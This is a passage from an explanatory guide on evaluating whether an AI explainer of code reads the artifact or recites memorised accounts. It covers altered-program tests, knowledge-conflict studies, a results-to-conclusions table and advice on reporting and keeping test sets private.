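The altered programs correspond to the first row. In the second row, following the document is a mistake because the document is false. Code can't be false about what a program does, since it determines what the program does. The invented rates also shouldn't be judged against the first row, because a document states its answer in words, while an explainer has to work it out from the code.

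Wu and colleagues also define a single number, *prior bias*, as the probability of a wrong response when the document is right and the model's prior answer is wrong. The invented explainer's prior bias would be 38% if all its answers without the code were wrong for the altered programs. That figure includes the 20 answers that matched neither version, so the three separate rates are more informative.

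Early studies of these conflicts seemed to disagree. In one, models ignored the document about 47% of the time, while in another they followed it about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to how the researchers made the false documents. Swapping one name can make a passage inconsistent, whereas a freshly written passage is coherent. A careless edit to a program may have the same effect if it contradicts the comments.

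Jeripity Venkata also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed a contradicting statement less often when they had already given their own answer in the conversation. Claude's rate fell from 99.1% to 85.1%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 98.4% to 84.0%. If an evaluator asks the baseline question first and then pastes the code into the same chat, the explainer may stick to its first answer, so the two conditions need separate sessions.

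A low prior-answer rate can also mean that the explainer had no prior answer to give. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on conflicts about capitals, authors and other facts. Some small models almost never gave the memorized author of a book, but they couldn't name the author even when there was no conflict. The evaluator should therefore separate out the programs for which the explainer gave the textbook answer without seeing the code.

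| Without the code | Altered program's answer | Textbook answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the textbook answer (170 programs) | 102 (60%) | 54 (32%) | 14 (8%) |
| Gave another answer (30 programs) | 22 (73%) | 2 (7%) | 6 (20%) |

Where there was a real conflict, the prior-answer rate was 32% rather than 28%. As expected, the second row resembles the results for unfamiliar programs, though 30 programs are too few to conclude much.

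Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the form of the question could shift how often a model gave its memorized answer by up to 95 percentage points. One form began "Of course, the capital of", which strongly encourages recall. A rate measured with one wording may not hold for another, so the evaluator should try several and report the rate for each.

### From results to conclusions

The table combines the four kinds of check. "High" and "low" describe the baseline relative to the explainer's score with the artifact.

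| Baseline | Recall probe | Altered artifact | Claim checks | Conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Any result | Not yet tested | Not yet tested | Accuracy says little about origin | Alter the artifact |
| Low | Recalls nothing | Follows the change | Claims hold up | Grounded with respect to the changes tested | Other kinds of change |
| High | Recites the account | Follows the change | Claims hold up | Knows the account but also reads the artifact | Subtler changes and longer artifacts |
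| High | Recites the account | Gives the published answer | Claims match the account | Relies on memory when the two conflict | The same changes with neutral names |
| High | Recalls nothing | Gives the answer the names suggest | Claims match the names | Guesses from cues | Misleading names with unchanged behaviour |
| Low | Recalls only after seeing the artifact | Gives the published answer | Claims match the account | Recognizes the artifact, then recites | Ask it to identify the artifact |
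| Low | Recalls nothing | Follows the change | Main claim holds, details fail | Main claim grounded, details probably confabulated | Change each detail separately |
| Low | Recalls nothing | Gives other wrong answers | Most claims fail | Can't read the artifact, or the information isn't there | Easier questions, or a probe of the activations |
| High | Recites the account | Mixed, with a clear familiarity effect | Mixed | Uses both sources | Separate results by type of change |

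The invented explainer belongs in the last row if a recall probe confirms that it can reproduce the textbook accounts. Its 62% might be an average of 90% on changed numbers and 34% on reversed comparisons, in which case users could trust it on changed numbers but not on reversed comparisons.

Real studies often run only some of the tests in the table. Haklay and colleagues showed that Claude could recite one circuit and that its accuracy fell when they replaced the experimental results with noise. They swapped heads' weights only to score how well the heads had been grouped. The natural next step would be to have the agent explain a model in which two heads' weights have been swapped.

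An evaluator should decide what counts as "high" or "follows the change" before seeing the results. Otherwise, with nine rows and some flexible thresholds, they can easily find a row that supports the conclusion they hoped for.

### What to report

Government bodies have begun to publish guidance on reporting AI evaluations. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, asks for the model's version and settings, the method, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Tests of where explanations come from need some further details:

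- The explainer's exact version and training cutoff, since an account published after the cutoff can't have been in its training data.
- Everything the explainer could see or use, including names, comments, documentation, web search and the number of tool calls allowed.
- What the evaluator supplied in place of the artifact for the baseline, and whether the wording and number of attempts were the same in both conditions.
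- Every kind of edit, how the evaluator confirmed that it changed the right answer, and how many edited programs the evaluator discarded and why.
- The judge's version and prompt, with its errors on a human-graded sample from each condition.
- The raw counts and, if possible, the result for every program and every run, so that others can repeat the paired test.

The evaluator should also list any prompts or grading rules that changed during the evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends recording what changed, why, and how it affected the results. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a prior-answer rate of 28% came from the first prompt tried or from the one of ten that gave the best result.

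If the evaluator publishes all 200 altered programs with their answers, later explainers may learn them in training and then explain them from prior knowledge. ISED suggests keeping part of a test set private for this reason. An evaluator could publish the editing procedure, a few dozen examples, and anonymously labeled results for every program, and keep the remaining code private for testing the next model.
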